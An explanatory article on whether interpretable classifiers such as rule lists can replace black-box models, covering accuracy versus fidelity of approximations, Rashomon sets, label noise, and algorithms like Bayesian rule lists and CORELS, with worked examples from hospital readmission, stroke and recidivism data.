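# Whether interpretable models can replace black-box classifiers: rule lists, falling rule lists and approximation

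## The three options: a readable model, a black box, or a black box with an approximation

A classifier is a procedure that uses a description of a case to assign it to one of a few classes. A hospital might use one to identify discharged patients likely to return within a month, and a court might use one to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Some classifiers are short enough to write on an index card, while others combine so many decision trees or numerical weights, hundreds of the former or millions of the latter, that nobody can follow how they reach a particular answer.

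Someone who needs a classifier for a consequential decision has three options. The first is an interpretable model, whose form is constrained so that a person can follow how it reaches each prediction. The second is a black box, a model that is too complicated for a person to follow or whose workings its owner keeps secret. The third is a black box with an approximation, which is a second, interpretable model trained to reproduce the black box's outputs. Researchers have disagreed for decades about which to prefer. Much of their disagreement is about facts, such as how much accuracy people lose, if any, by using an interpretable model, and when they can trust an approximation.

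### Training, testing and scoring

To build a classifier, an analyst collects past cases with known outcomes. Each case has features (age, number of earlier admissions) and a label (returned, did not return). A learning algorithm then searches a chosen family of models for one that fits these training cases well. A model that memorised every training case would fit them perfectly but be useless for a new patient, so the analyst holds back some cases, called the test set, and scores the finished model on those. When data are scarce, the analyst can instead use cross-validation, which means splitting the cases into ten parts, training on nine, testing on the tenth, and repeating until each part has been used once for testing.

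Accuracy is the share of test cases that a model gets right, and error is the share it gets wrong. Both can mislead when one class is rare. If 5 patients in 100 return to hospital, a model that predicts "no return" for everybody is 95% accurate but identifies none of the patients who return.

For that reason many studies also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). For a model that outputs a score or a probability, this is the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two patients who returned had scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three who did not return had 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The returning patient has the higher score in five of the six pairs of one returning and one non-returning patient (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order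 of the scores counts, so a model can have a high AUROC even if all its probabilities are far too high.

### Complicated models and secret ones

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" for functions that are either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Deep neural networks are usually too complicated to comprehend. The standard example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate a person's risk of being arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. According to Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation indicates that people could read the model if the company published it.

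Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. Publishing COMPAS would let people inspect it, but a large neural network would be about as hard to follow even if all its weights were published. A company that charges for each prediction has a commercial reason to keep its model secret, since it could lose its income if anyone could compute the prediction for free.

### What makes a model interpretable

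Rudin calls interpretability domain-specific, so no single definition covers every use. She describes an interpretable model as one with constraints on its form that make it useful to someone or that match what people know about the subject. For example, predicted risk may be allowed only to rise as a certain measurement rises. For tables of meaningful features, such as age or number of past strokes, the usual constraint is sparsity, which means using few features and few rules, because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. Sparsity does not carry over to photographs. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, doubt that anyone would find an image classifier interpretable because it used only a few pixels. They add that even with tables, the sparsest model is not always the most interpretable, since people distrust very simple accounts of complex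 matters.

The computer scientist Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, split the idea into several properties that a model can have separately:

- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: every input, parameter and calculation has a plain meaning of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand how the learning procedure behaves, for instance that it always converges to one solution.

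A linear formula with two thousand named features is decomposable, but nobody could work through it at a bedside. Lipton concluded that no type of model is inherently interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. This is a fair warning about rule lists, because a person can read each line in a list of 300 rules but not take in the whole list. Lipton also noted that a decision tree can be very large while the path any one case takes through it stays short, so a person may be able to check a single prediction without understanding the whole model.

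Whether a model is readable depends partly on the reader. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that someone responding to an imminent disaster needs a simpler account than a loan officer who has more time, and that experts may prefer a larger and more sophisticated model to a small one. According to *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025), the philosophers Zhou and Danks hold that interpretability is relative to a particular audience, such as engineers, users or the people affected by the model's decisions, and is not an intrinsic property of the model.

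Methods for measuring interpretability are less developed than these distinctions. In their survey, Guidotti and colleagues found no real experiments on how long people take to understand an explanation. Researchers counted rules or measured the depth of trees instead. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still described interpretability as an ill-defined concept. Studies that report one model is more interpretable than another have often shown only that it is smaller.

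### How a rule list works

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the prediction. The if-part of a rule is its condition, and the number or share of cases that the rule covers is its support. Here is an invented list for predicting whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days:

1. If the patient had three or more admissions in the past year, predict return.
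2. Otherwise, if the patient is under 50, predict no return.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has heart failure and lives alone, predict return.
4. Otherwise, predict no return.

Ben is 71, had one admission in the past year, has heart failure and lives with a daughter. Rules 1 and 2 do not apply to him, and rule 3 does not apply because he does not live alone. The last line therefore applies, and it predicts no return.

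Ana is 44 and had four admissions. She meets the conditions of both rule 1 and rule 2, which give opposite predictions. Rule 1 comes first, so the prediction is that she will return. Swapping the two rules would flip her prediction without changing the wording of either. Each rule therefore has an unwritten condition that none of the rules above it applied. Rule 3, for example, covers only patients aged 50 or over with fewer than three admissions, but someone who read it alone would not see that.

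The computer scientist Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, introduced the form under the name "decision list". Formally, a decision list is a sequence of pairs

(f₁, v₁), (f₂, v₂), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ)

in which each fⱼ is a condition, each vⱼ is a prediction of 0 or 1, and the last condition fᵣ is always true. For a case x the output is vⱼ, where j is the smallest index for which fⱼ(x) is true. The always-true last line guarantees that every case gets an answer. Rivest suggested reading such a list as a general pattern with its exceptions put first. Later versions often attach a probability to each rule in place of a bare 0 or 1.

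A rule list is a decision tree with branches on one side only, as Rudin and colleagues note, and anyone can turn a tree into a rule list by writing each path from the top to a leaf as a rule. Lists learned from real data can be as short as the invented one. Rudin prints one that the CORELS algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

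### Accuracy and fidelity

An interpretable model makes decisions using the same rules that people read. With an approximation, the black box still makes every prediction, and people consult the approximation to learn about the black box. To build the approximation, an analyst runs a set of cases through the black box, records its outputs, and trains a small tree or rule list to predict those outputs instead of the real outcomes. The approximation may be global, covering all the inputs of interest, or local, covering only inputs that resemble one particular case.

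Guidotti and colleagues define two scores, accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is how often a model's predictions match what happened, and fidelity is how often an approximation's outputs match the black box's. Both are calculated the same way, but with the black box's output in place of the true answer for fidelity. The next table uses ten invented patients, with "yes" meaning a return to hospital.

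| Patient | What happened | Black box | Approximation | Black box right? | Approximation matches black box? | Approximation right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 4 | yes | no | no | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| 6 | no | no | no | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 7 | no | no | no | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
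| 8 | no | no | no | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 9 | no | no | no | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 10 | no | no | no | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Total | | | | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The black box is 80% accurate. The approximation has a fidelity of 90% but an accuracy of only 70%, because it reproduces the black box's mistakes on patients 4 and 5 and adds one on patient 3. Copying a mistake raises fidelity but lowers accuracy. If the single disagreement fell on patient 5 instead of patient 3, fidelity would stay at 90%, but the approximation's accuracy would also be 90%, higher than the black box's. Neither score can replace the other, so a report that an approximation is "90% accurate" is ambiguous unless it says whether the approximation was compared with the black box's predictions or with the correct answers.

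Fidelity also depends on the population of inputs, so a figure for last year's patients at one hospital may not hold at another hospital with older patients. And fidelity measures only whether outputs agree. Rudin gives the example of a black box that predicts arrest from age and criminal history but doesn't use race. Because race correlates with both features in the data, an approximation based on race could match most of the black box's outputs and still be wrong about which features the black box uses. To be faithful, an approximation must also be right about those features, so faithfulness requires more than fidelity.

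### How the dispute arose

Rivest's interest in decision lists was mathematical. He proved that, when each condition may combine at most k attributes, decision lists can express everything that decision trees of depth k can and more, and that an algorithm can learn them efficiently from examples. One of his proofs about their expressive power relied on a false claim. *Research Note on Decision Lists* (Kohavi and Benson, 1993) refutes the claim with a counterexample and proves a stronger theorem that implies Rivest's. Rivest's algorithm looks for a list that agrees with every example. In medicine or criminal justice there is usually no such list, because two people with identical features can have different outcomes, so his result left open how well rule lists would do on such records.

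In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Breiman (2001) made the case for opaque models. He described two cultures in statistics. One, to which he assigned 98% of statisticians, assumed that a known type of formula had generated the data and estimated its coefficients. The other treated the mechanism as unknown and judged a model by how well it predicted new cases. Breiman argued for the second culture and held that accuracy and simplicity conflict. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, in which many trees vote, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten data sets he compared, though the margin varied widely. Its error rate was 3.4% against the tree's 12.4% in recognising letters, but 24.2% against 25.3% in predicting diabetes. He advised researchers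 to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

Breiman's evidence is narrower than his conclusion. The single trees in his comparison came from CART, a 1984 method that builds a tree one split at a time and never revises a poor split. The comparison shows that forests beat CART trees, but not whether they would beat the best tree of the same size. His division into cultures also differs from the division between readable and opaque models. His algorithmic culture includes decision trees, and it would also include a rule list that an algorithm learns from data and that is evaluated on a test set.

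Explaining black boxes after they are built became a field of its own. Craven and Shavlik were approximating complicated models with simpler ones in the mid-1990s, and Rudin and colleagues date the label "explainable AI", or XAI, to about 2016. Two methods from that period spread widely. LIME fits a simple model around a single prediction, and SHAP divides a prediction among the features. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018, added to the demand for explanations. It requires "meaningful explanations of the logic involved" in some automated decisions, as Guidotti and colleagues quote it, although legal scholars disagree about how far the right extends. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) still calls explanation after the fact the dominant approach to opaque models, and criticises it.

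In a 2019 paper, Rudin urged people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. She argued that an equally accurate interpretable model is often available when the features are meaningful. She also argued that an approximation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched it everywhere could replace it. Rudin and colleagues make exceptions for low-stakes uses such as advertising, and for tasks where a person can check or correct the output afterwards.

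The value of approximating a black box is still disputed. Lipton observed that an explanation can be useful without revealing a mechanism, as when a diagnostic model points a doctor to similar past cases. But *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a work in the philosophy of science, argues that a second model that reproduces a black box's results shows one way the black box might work, not how it does work.

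Some of the newest results slightly favour the black box. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box reached an AUROC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature and 0.895 for a predictor built from SHAP explanations. The paper presents this as support for keeping the black box and explaining it, but grants that the result does not settle the debate. The gap of 0.017 is a real loss in performance, but it applies to one kind of interpretable model, and a more accurate readable model may exist that the study did not try.

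## Why an accurate simple model may exist

Choosing an interpretable model over a black box is easy if the two are about equally accurate. Rudin says they often are, but her claim applies mainly to tables of meaningful features. Once the analyst has prepared such data, she writes, logistic regression (a weighted sum of features converted into a probability) and rule lists often do about as well as deep neural networks, random forests and boosted trees (many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it). The choice of algorithm matters much more for photographs and sound recordings, whose features are raw pixels or sound samples.

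Rudin adds that changing the settings of one algorithm can alter its accuracy more than switching to another algorithm would. She also thinks published comparisons exaggerate the differences between algorithms. Reviewers often reject papers that report small gains, which gives researchers a reason to leave out strong competitors or tune them carelessly.

### The New York power grid

Rudin came to work on interpretable models through a project on New York City's electricity grid. In the late 1990s the power company Con Edison proposed that its old records could help predict failures, and in 2004 it began testing the idea with Columbia University. *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, 2012) describes the resulting models, some of which ranked manholes by their risk of fire or explosion. Others ranked feeders, the large cables that carry power out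 from substations, by their risk of failure, using about 300 features per feeder. The researchers chose features that engineers would recognise, so the engineers could find faults in a model and suggest additions.

The messy records included dispatchers' shorthand notes, accounting data on cables going back to the 1890s, and results from a new inspection programme. According to Rudin, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly, because the team corrected problems in the data set and discovered false assumptions about how the data were generated. The most accurate models the team found were sparse and were built over several such rounds.

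Suppose a readable model gives the oldest cables the lowest risk. An engineer would find that odd and might discover that the company had deleted its records of old cables that failed. An analyst who saw only a black box's accuracy score would have no reason to check the records.

Rudin gives no figure for the improvement. Repaired data would also help a black box, so the case is better evidence for using a readable model during development than for deploying one. The 1% figure is more relevant to deployment, but it comes from one project.

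### Many near-best models

Rudin's explanation for such small differences rests on the Rashomon set, which is the set of all models in a class whose error is within a chosen margin of the best. Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Let F be a class of models, let L̂(f) be the share of training cases that model f gets wrong, and let f̂ be the model in F with the lowest training error. For a margin θ, the Rashomon set is

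{ f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }.

If the best model has an error of 20% and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in the class with an error of 21% or less. The class can include different types of models, such as boosted trees and short rule lists.

The argument starts from the fact that data are finite. Suppose two models disagree on 100 of 1,000 test cases, and one is right on 55 of those while the other is right on 45. The first model scores one percentage point higher, but two equally accurate models that disagree on 100 cases would show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. A thousand cases are therefore too few to show which model is better, and the same is true when comparing either one with any other model that has a similar score.

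The number of such models can be enormous. If a class of models can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no predictions on 1,000 training cases, its best model makes no training errors. With a margin of one percentage point, the Rashomon set then includes every pattern with at most ten errors, and there are more than 10²³ of those. But many of these models would do badly on new cases.

Rudin then reasons that a large set of models with diverse predictions probably includes some that a simpler function can approximate well, and that this simpler function may also belong to the set. The models must be diverse because a million slight variations on one neural network would be no more likely than the original to have a simple equivalent. She presents this as a theory, and her evidence is that algorithms as different as random forests, neural networks and support vector machines often perform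 similarly on the same data.

### What the theorems prove

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) expressed the argument mathematically in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, later retitled *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. They consider a complex class of models F₂ and a simple class F₁ inside it. Each model f has a true error L(f), which is its error over the whole population from which the cases come.

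Their basic theorem assumes that at least one simple model has a true error within γ of the best model in F₂, which they write f₂*. Let f̂₁ be the simple model with the lowest training error on n cases. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε,

L̂(f̂₁) ≤ L(f₂*) + γ + √( ln(1/ε) / 2n ).

With 10,000 cases, γ = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, the last term is about 0.012, so the best simple model's training error is at most 3.2 percentage points above the true error of the best complex model. A matching lower bound limits how much overfitting can reduce that training error, and this bound is tighter when the simple class has fewer models.

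The theorem assumes that a good simple model exists, which is the point in dispute. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check this assumption, because it concerns true errors. They therefore looked for conditions that would make it likely to hold.

One approach uses the Rashomon ratio, the share of models in a class that belong to its Rashomon set. Suppose the simple class were a random sample of k models from the complex one. If the ratio is R, the chance that all k models are outside the Rashomon set is about (1 − R)ᵏ. For a complex class of 100,000 models with a ratio of 1%, a sample of 526 models is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. With a ratio of 0.1%, the sample needs 5,156 models. The researchers call this set-up artificial, since nobody chooses a simple class at random.

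A more realistic theorem requires that a small change to a model changes its loss (its penalty for wrong predictions) only slightly, and that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within some distance δ of it. The set then contains at least k simple models whenever k of its members are all more than 2δ apart.

It is uncertain whether rule lists satisfy the second condition. A rule list is a piecewise constant function, because it gives the same prediction to everyone covered by the same rule. The paper cites a result that piecewise constant functions can approximate suitably smooth functions of d features with an error proportional to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of pieces. With ten features, halving the error therefore takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many pieces, so a rule list that approximates the function closely enough may exist but be far too long to read.

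### How large the sets are

Semenova and colleagues tested the idea on 38 public classification data sets. On each, they trained logistic regression, CART trees, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. Nobody can measure the Rashomon set of all five families together, so they used decision trees of depth seven as a stand-in. They sampled 250,000 trees for each split of the data and counted a tree as near-best if its error was within 5 points of the lowest any algorithm achieved.

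On every data set studied that had a large Rashomon ratio, all five algorithms had training accuracies within about 5 points of each other and did nearly as well on new cases. The algorithms also performed similarly on some data sets with small ratios, so similar performance does not imply a large ratio. Five points is a generous margin, since it could mean 500 more errors in a consequential decision about 10,000 people.

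A "large" ratio here is about 10⁻³⁷%, and a "small" one is 10⁻⁴⁰% or less. Even at the large ratio, a random sample would need more than 10³⁹ models to have a 99% chance of including a near-best one, but choosing five rules from 1,000 candidate conditions gives fewer than 10¹⁷ rule lists. If rule lists were no better than randomly chosen trees, almost certainly none of them would be near-best. The argument therefore depends on simple models being much better than random ones, which is plausible because a learning algorithm picks conditions that relate to the outcome.

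The ratio also depends on how the analyst defines the class of models. Adding useless models to the class lowers the ratio without removing any good ones. The researchers note that highly correlated features also lower it.

They suggest an easier test, which is to run several standard algorithms and search for an interpretable model if they all perform about the same. This is useful even though similar performance does not prove that the Rashomon set is large. If a small tree is among the models that tie, the analyst already has an accurate interpretable model, but if only black boxes tie, the evidence that one exists is weaker.

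### Why noise helps simple models

Many outcomes people want to predict are partly random. Whether someone is arrested within two years may depend on whether they find a job, which is not among the features. Researchers call this randomness label noise, and the simplest version flips each yes-or-no label with probability r.

Suppose a model had an error of e before the flips. Afterwards it is wrong in two situations: it was wrong before and the label stayed the same, or it was right before and the label flipped. The new error is

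e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = r + (1 − 2r)e.

Noise therefore multiplies the gap in error between any two models by 1 − 2r. The next table shows this effect for a black box with 10% error and a rule list with 14% error.

| Share of labels flipped (r) | Black box error | Rule list error | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 14.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 18.0% | 21.2% | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 26.0% | 28.4% | 2.4 |
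| 0.3 | 34.0% | 35.6% | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 42.0% | 42.8% | 0.8 |

With a margin of 2 points, the rule list is outside the Rashomon set at first but inside it once r reaches 0.25.

The meaning of the 1.6-point gap at r = 0.3 depends on the source of the noise. If the outcomes themselves are unpredictable, the gap is the real difference in how often the two models predict what happens. If clerks recorded 30% of the outcomes wrongly, the black box is still 4 points better at predicting the true outcomes, and the recording errors make the measured gap smaller.

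Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace a longer route from noise to simplicity. It has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. The variance of a yes-or-no error is e(1 − e), so for the black box in the table it rises from 0.09 to about 0.22 as r goes from 0 to 0.3. The researchers prove that variance rises with r, and prove similar results for noise that differs between groups or is concentrated near the boundary between classes.
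2. More variable errors allow a wider gap between training error and error on new cases.
3. An analyst notices the gap in cross-validation and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. Near-best models make up a larger share of the simpler class, so the analyst may be able to find an even simpler model that does well.

To test the third step, the researchers added noise to four data sets and used cross-validation to choose the depth of CART trees. The best depth fell as noise rose. For the fourth step, they proved that the Rashomon ratio is larger for trees of depth d than for trees of depth d + 1. The two main assumptions are that every leaf of every near-best tree gets clearly more cases right than wrong, and that at least d features are too weak to yield a near-best tree on their own. Calculations with trees or linear models on 19 data sets showed the same pattern. For ridge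 regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, they proved directly that adding noise to the features raises the ratio.

They also tested what happens if the analyst keeps the same class of models. On 12 data sets, they flipped up to 25% of the labels and counted all the near-best trees of depth four, repeating this 25 times at each noise level. On average, the number of near-best trees rose with noise.

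These results support Rudin's argument, with some limits. In the fourth step, "near-best" means close to the best model in the simpler class. The comparison with a black box comes from the third step, where cross-validation shows that the simpler class predicts new cases at least as well. Models in a simpler class may also still be hard to read. The researchers found that noise also reduced the best number of trees in a boosted model, but that model may still have too many trees for anyone to follow. They acknowledge that most of the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is experimental.

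*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that even if a complex process generated the data, label noise would still force an analyst to use a simpler model to avoid overfitting. How much simpler depends on the amount of data, since more cases make it possible to fit a complicated pattern despite the noise.

### When simplicity must cost accuracy

Sometimes no accurate simple model exists. Suppose ten features are independent coin flips and the outcome is "yes" when an odd number of them come up heads. A model that uses all ten can be right every time. A rule list with three rules and three features in each uses at most nine, so it does no better than guessing. Real risk data rarely look like this, but the example shows that the Rashomon argument cannot hold for every problem. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) says a trade-off arises when the set of accurate models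 contains no interpretable one, so choosing an interpretable model means losing some accuracy.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, worked out when requiring interpretability reduces accuracy. They treat interpretability as a constraint that limits the analyst to a subset of the available models. The error of a learned model then has two parts. Approximation error is the lowest true error of any model the analyst may choose. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model using limited data. The constraint can never reduce approximation error, because every interpretable model was already available, but it can reduce estimation error.

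Suppose the best possible black box has an error of 10% and the best possible rule list has 12%. With 500 training cases, limited data might add 6 points to the black box's error and 2 to the rule list's, so the rule list is more accurate, with an error of 14% against 16%. With a million cases, limited data adds almost nothing to either, and the black box is more accurate, with an error of about 10% against 12%. These numbers are invented, but they show how researchers can correctly report that interpretability reduces accuracy, makes no difference or improves it. An interpretable model that matches a black box today may fall behind after a hospital has collected ten more years of records.

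Dziugaite and colleagues also explain why clean data can favour black boxes. In general, estimation error is roughly proportional to √(C/m), where C measures the flexibility of the model class and m is the number of training cases. If the class can reach an error close to zero, estimation error may be proportional to C/m instead. When C/m is 0.01, the first rate gives 0.1 and the second gives 0.01. A flexible class can then learn quickly, so the simple class loses much of its advantage. Together with the work on noise, this suggests that interpretable models are most likely to match black boxes when outcomes are hard to predict and data are limited.

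### Choosing among equally good models

Having many near-best models also creates a problem, because they can treat the same person differently. Two models that are each 70% accurate may disagree about 60% of people if they make their mistakes on different people. Someone could be denied parole because of which of two equally accurate models an analyst chose.

Noise makes an accurate simple model more likely to exist, but it also tends to make the models in the Rashomon set disagree more. In their 2023 paper, Semenova and colleagues measure this disagreement as pattern diversity, the average share of cases on which two patterns of predictions from the set differ. They prove that it cannot exceed 2(L + θ)(1 − L − θ) + 2θ, where L is the best model's training error and θ is the most by which another model's error can exceed L if it is in the set. If θ is 1 percentage point, the limit is about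 13% when L is 5% and about 45% when L is 30%. In their experiments, diversity tended to rise with noise on most data sets.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes between the number of near-best models, how much their predictions differ, and how much the features they use differ. Two models can make the same predictions from different features, as an approximation and its black box can.

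Rudin sees having many good models as an advantage. If many trees are equally accurate, experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them, or add requirements without losing accuracy. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes methods that search the Rashomon set for models that discriminate less, but points out that arbitrary predictions can also come from the training data and the learning procedure. Even if an analyst always picked the best rule list, a different sample of past defendants might have produced a different list.

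Black boxes also have this problem, so it is not a reason to prefer them. An interpretable model at least lets a defendant see which rule decided the case and ask why the court uses it instead of an equally accurate alternative, though the court would still need to answer that question.

### Finding the model

A model can exist without anyone being able to find it. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with formulas of the form "A₁ or A₂ or A₃", where each part is a list of conditions joined by "and". These formulas are easy to read. But if the problem classes RP and NP differ, as computer scientists widely believe, no algorithm can reliably find a good formula of this form in a reasonable time as the number of features grows, even when one fits the data perfectly.

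An efficient algorithm does exist for an equivalent but longer form of the formula, a series of three-way "or" statements joined by "and". With 20 features there are 40 possible conditions (each feature or its negation) and therefore 40³ = 64,000 triples. The algorithm can find an accurate combination of these, but the result may be too long to read. In this case, finding a readable model takes more computing time, even though a perfectly accurate one exists.

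That is a worst case, and researchers have made progress on practical ones. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, report that computing the full Rashomon set takes immense time and memory even for sparse decision trees. Their algorithm, PRAXIS, approximates the set using orders of magnitude less time and memory, and regularly recovers almost all of it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys related methods, including one from 2025 that lists sparse trees in order, starting with the best, so an analyst can stop after finding enough good ones.

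Searching across families is harder. For neural networks, computing the exact Rashomon set is generally intractable, so *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* counts only the near-best models that particular training procedures reach, and can miss many others. *CASHomon Sets* (2026), which extends Rashomon sets to several model classes at once, gives a regression example with 30 data points in which varying the settings of one standard method reached only part of the set.

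An analyst with a list of near-best trees can test the most readable ones on new cases and compare them with the black box, rather than rely on a general argument that an accurate simple model probably exists. If none of these trees is accurate enough, a rule list or another kind of interpretable model might be.

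## Learning a rule list from data

Learning a rule list takes three steps. The analyst turns each feature into yes/no features, an algorithm mines the combinations that are common enough to serve as conditions, and a search chooses some of these conditions and puts them in order. The first two steps limit what the search can find.

### Cutting numbers into bins

Some features are already yes/no, such as whether a patient takes a certain drug, but numbers need cut points to become yes/no features. In *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) learned rule lists that predict stroke within a year of a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat. They used a yes/no feature for each of 4,146 drugs and medical conditions, and they cut age at 50, 60, 70 and 80.

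Cutting a number into bins loses information. Suppose the risk of stroke rises steadily from 5% at age 60 to 15% at age 70. A list with a single bin for ages 60 to 70 predicts a risk of about 10% for everyone in it, which is too high at 61 and too low at 69. If the risk instead jumps at 65, a list with cuts only at 60 and 70 can't show the jump. Adding cuts reduces these losses but creates more candidate conditions, each covering fewer people.

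The choice of bins can determine which rules are possible. The news organisation ProPublica published the Broward County arrest data with three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) replaced these with finer groups for young people. Two of the three rules in the list it presents depend on the finer groups.

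### Mining the candidate conditions

The mining algorithm keeps every combination of features that meets a minimum support. Letham and colleagues allowed at most two features per condition and required each condition to hold for at least 10% of patients. Their features form more than 8 million pairs, but only about 2,200 conditions met these requirements. The algorithm can skip many pairs without checking them, because a pair can never be more common than either of its members. If only 4% of patients take a drug, every pair that includes it falls below the 10% minimum. Standard mining algorithms all return the same set, so the choice between them affects only speed.

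With a minimum support of 10%, a disorder that triples the risk of stroke but affects 2% of patients can't appear in any rule. A lower minimum would allow it, but would also allow many conditions that match the outcome by coincidence and make the search take longer. The limit on features per condition also restricts which rules are possible. *Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists* (Yang, Rudin and Seltzer, 2016) usually allowed two features, but allowed three for predicting who won a game of tic-tac-toe, since a winning line has three squares.

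A set of 1,000 conditions allows about 10³⁰ ordered lists of up to ten rules, so researchers have looked for ways to avoid checking them all.

### Greedy construction

A greedy algorithm picks the rule that looks best on its own, sets aside the people it covers, and repeats this on the rest until no useful rule remains. Researchers call this "separate and conquer". According to *Directional Decision Lists* (2015), it is the traditional way to learn decision lists and takes much less computation than mining all the conditions first.

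The algorithm never revisits a rule after choosing it. A rule that looks best at the top may leave behind a group that is hard to classify, and the algorithm can only add more rules to compensate. Decision-tree methods such as CART have the same flaw. In Letham and colleagues' tic-tac-toe test, CART was 90% accurate and a related tree method, C5.0, was 94% accurate, although a perfect tree exists. Their own rule lists were 100% accurate. However, the rule lists had an advantage because they started with sets of three squares already mined from the data, while the trees had to assemble each line one square at a time.

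### Bayesian rule lists

Letham and colleagues' method, Bayesian rule lists, assigns a probability to every possible list. Before seeing the data, the analyst states roughly how many rules the list should have and how many features each rule should use, and lists near those values start with a higher probability. The data then favour lists whose rules separate the two outcomes. If rule j covers N₁ people with the outcome and N₀ without it, the probability of list d is proportional to

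prior(d) × the product over all rules of N₁! N₀! / (N₁ + N₀ + 1)!

If a rule covers ten people and nine have the outcome, its term is 9! × 1! / 11! = 1/110. If five do, its term is 5! × 5! / 11! = 1/2,772, about 25 times smaller. Each rule also gets a predicted probability of (N₁ + 1)/(N₁ + N₀ + 2), which is 10/12, or 83%, in the first case.

To search, the algorithm starts from a random list and repeatedly proposes to move, add or remove one rule. It always accepts a change that makes the list sufficiently more probable, and it sometimes accepts one that makes the list less probable, so it can undo an early mistake. For the stroke data, Letham and colleagues ran three such searches from different starting points until their results agreed, which usually took 50,000 steps. From one of their five training samples they obtained this list:

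1. If the patient has hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) and is over 60, the stroke risk is 58.9%.
2. Otherwise, if the patient has a cerebrovascular disorder, 47.8%.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has had a transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke"), 23.8%.
4. Otherwise, if the patient has a narrowed or blocked carotid artery without infarction, 15.8%.
5. Otherwise, if the patient has an altered state of consciousness and is over 60, 16.0%.
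6. Otherwise, if the patient is 70 or younger, 4.6%.
7. Otherwise, 8.7%.

The list is longer than the roughly three rules the analyst asked for because the data outweighed that preference. The risks mostly decrease down the list, but they rise slightly at lines 5 and 7. A falling rule list would not allow either rise, since its risk may never increase from one line to the next. Averaging the predictions of all the sampled lists raised the AUROC from 0.756 to 0.775, but nobody could read the averaged model.

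Yang and colleagues kept this probability model and made the search more than 100 times faster. They store each condition as a string with one bit per person, and after changing a rule they recalculate only the part of the list that the change affects. They also proved an upper bound on how probable a list can be, given the rules it starts with. If that bound is below the probability of the best list found so far, the search can skip every list that starts with those rules. Their program applies this bound only to the first rule of each new search, and it still can't guarantee that the list it finds is the most probable one.

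### CORELS and its bounds

CORELS, the algorithm of Angelino and colleagues, checks every opening in this way and stops only when it has examined or ruled out every list. It looks for the list with the lowest score, where

score = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The analyst sets λ, the penalty for each rule in the list. The final "otherwise" line doesn't count as a rule. At λ = 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it prevents errors on more than 1% of the training cases.

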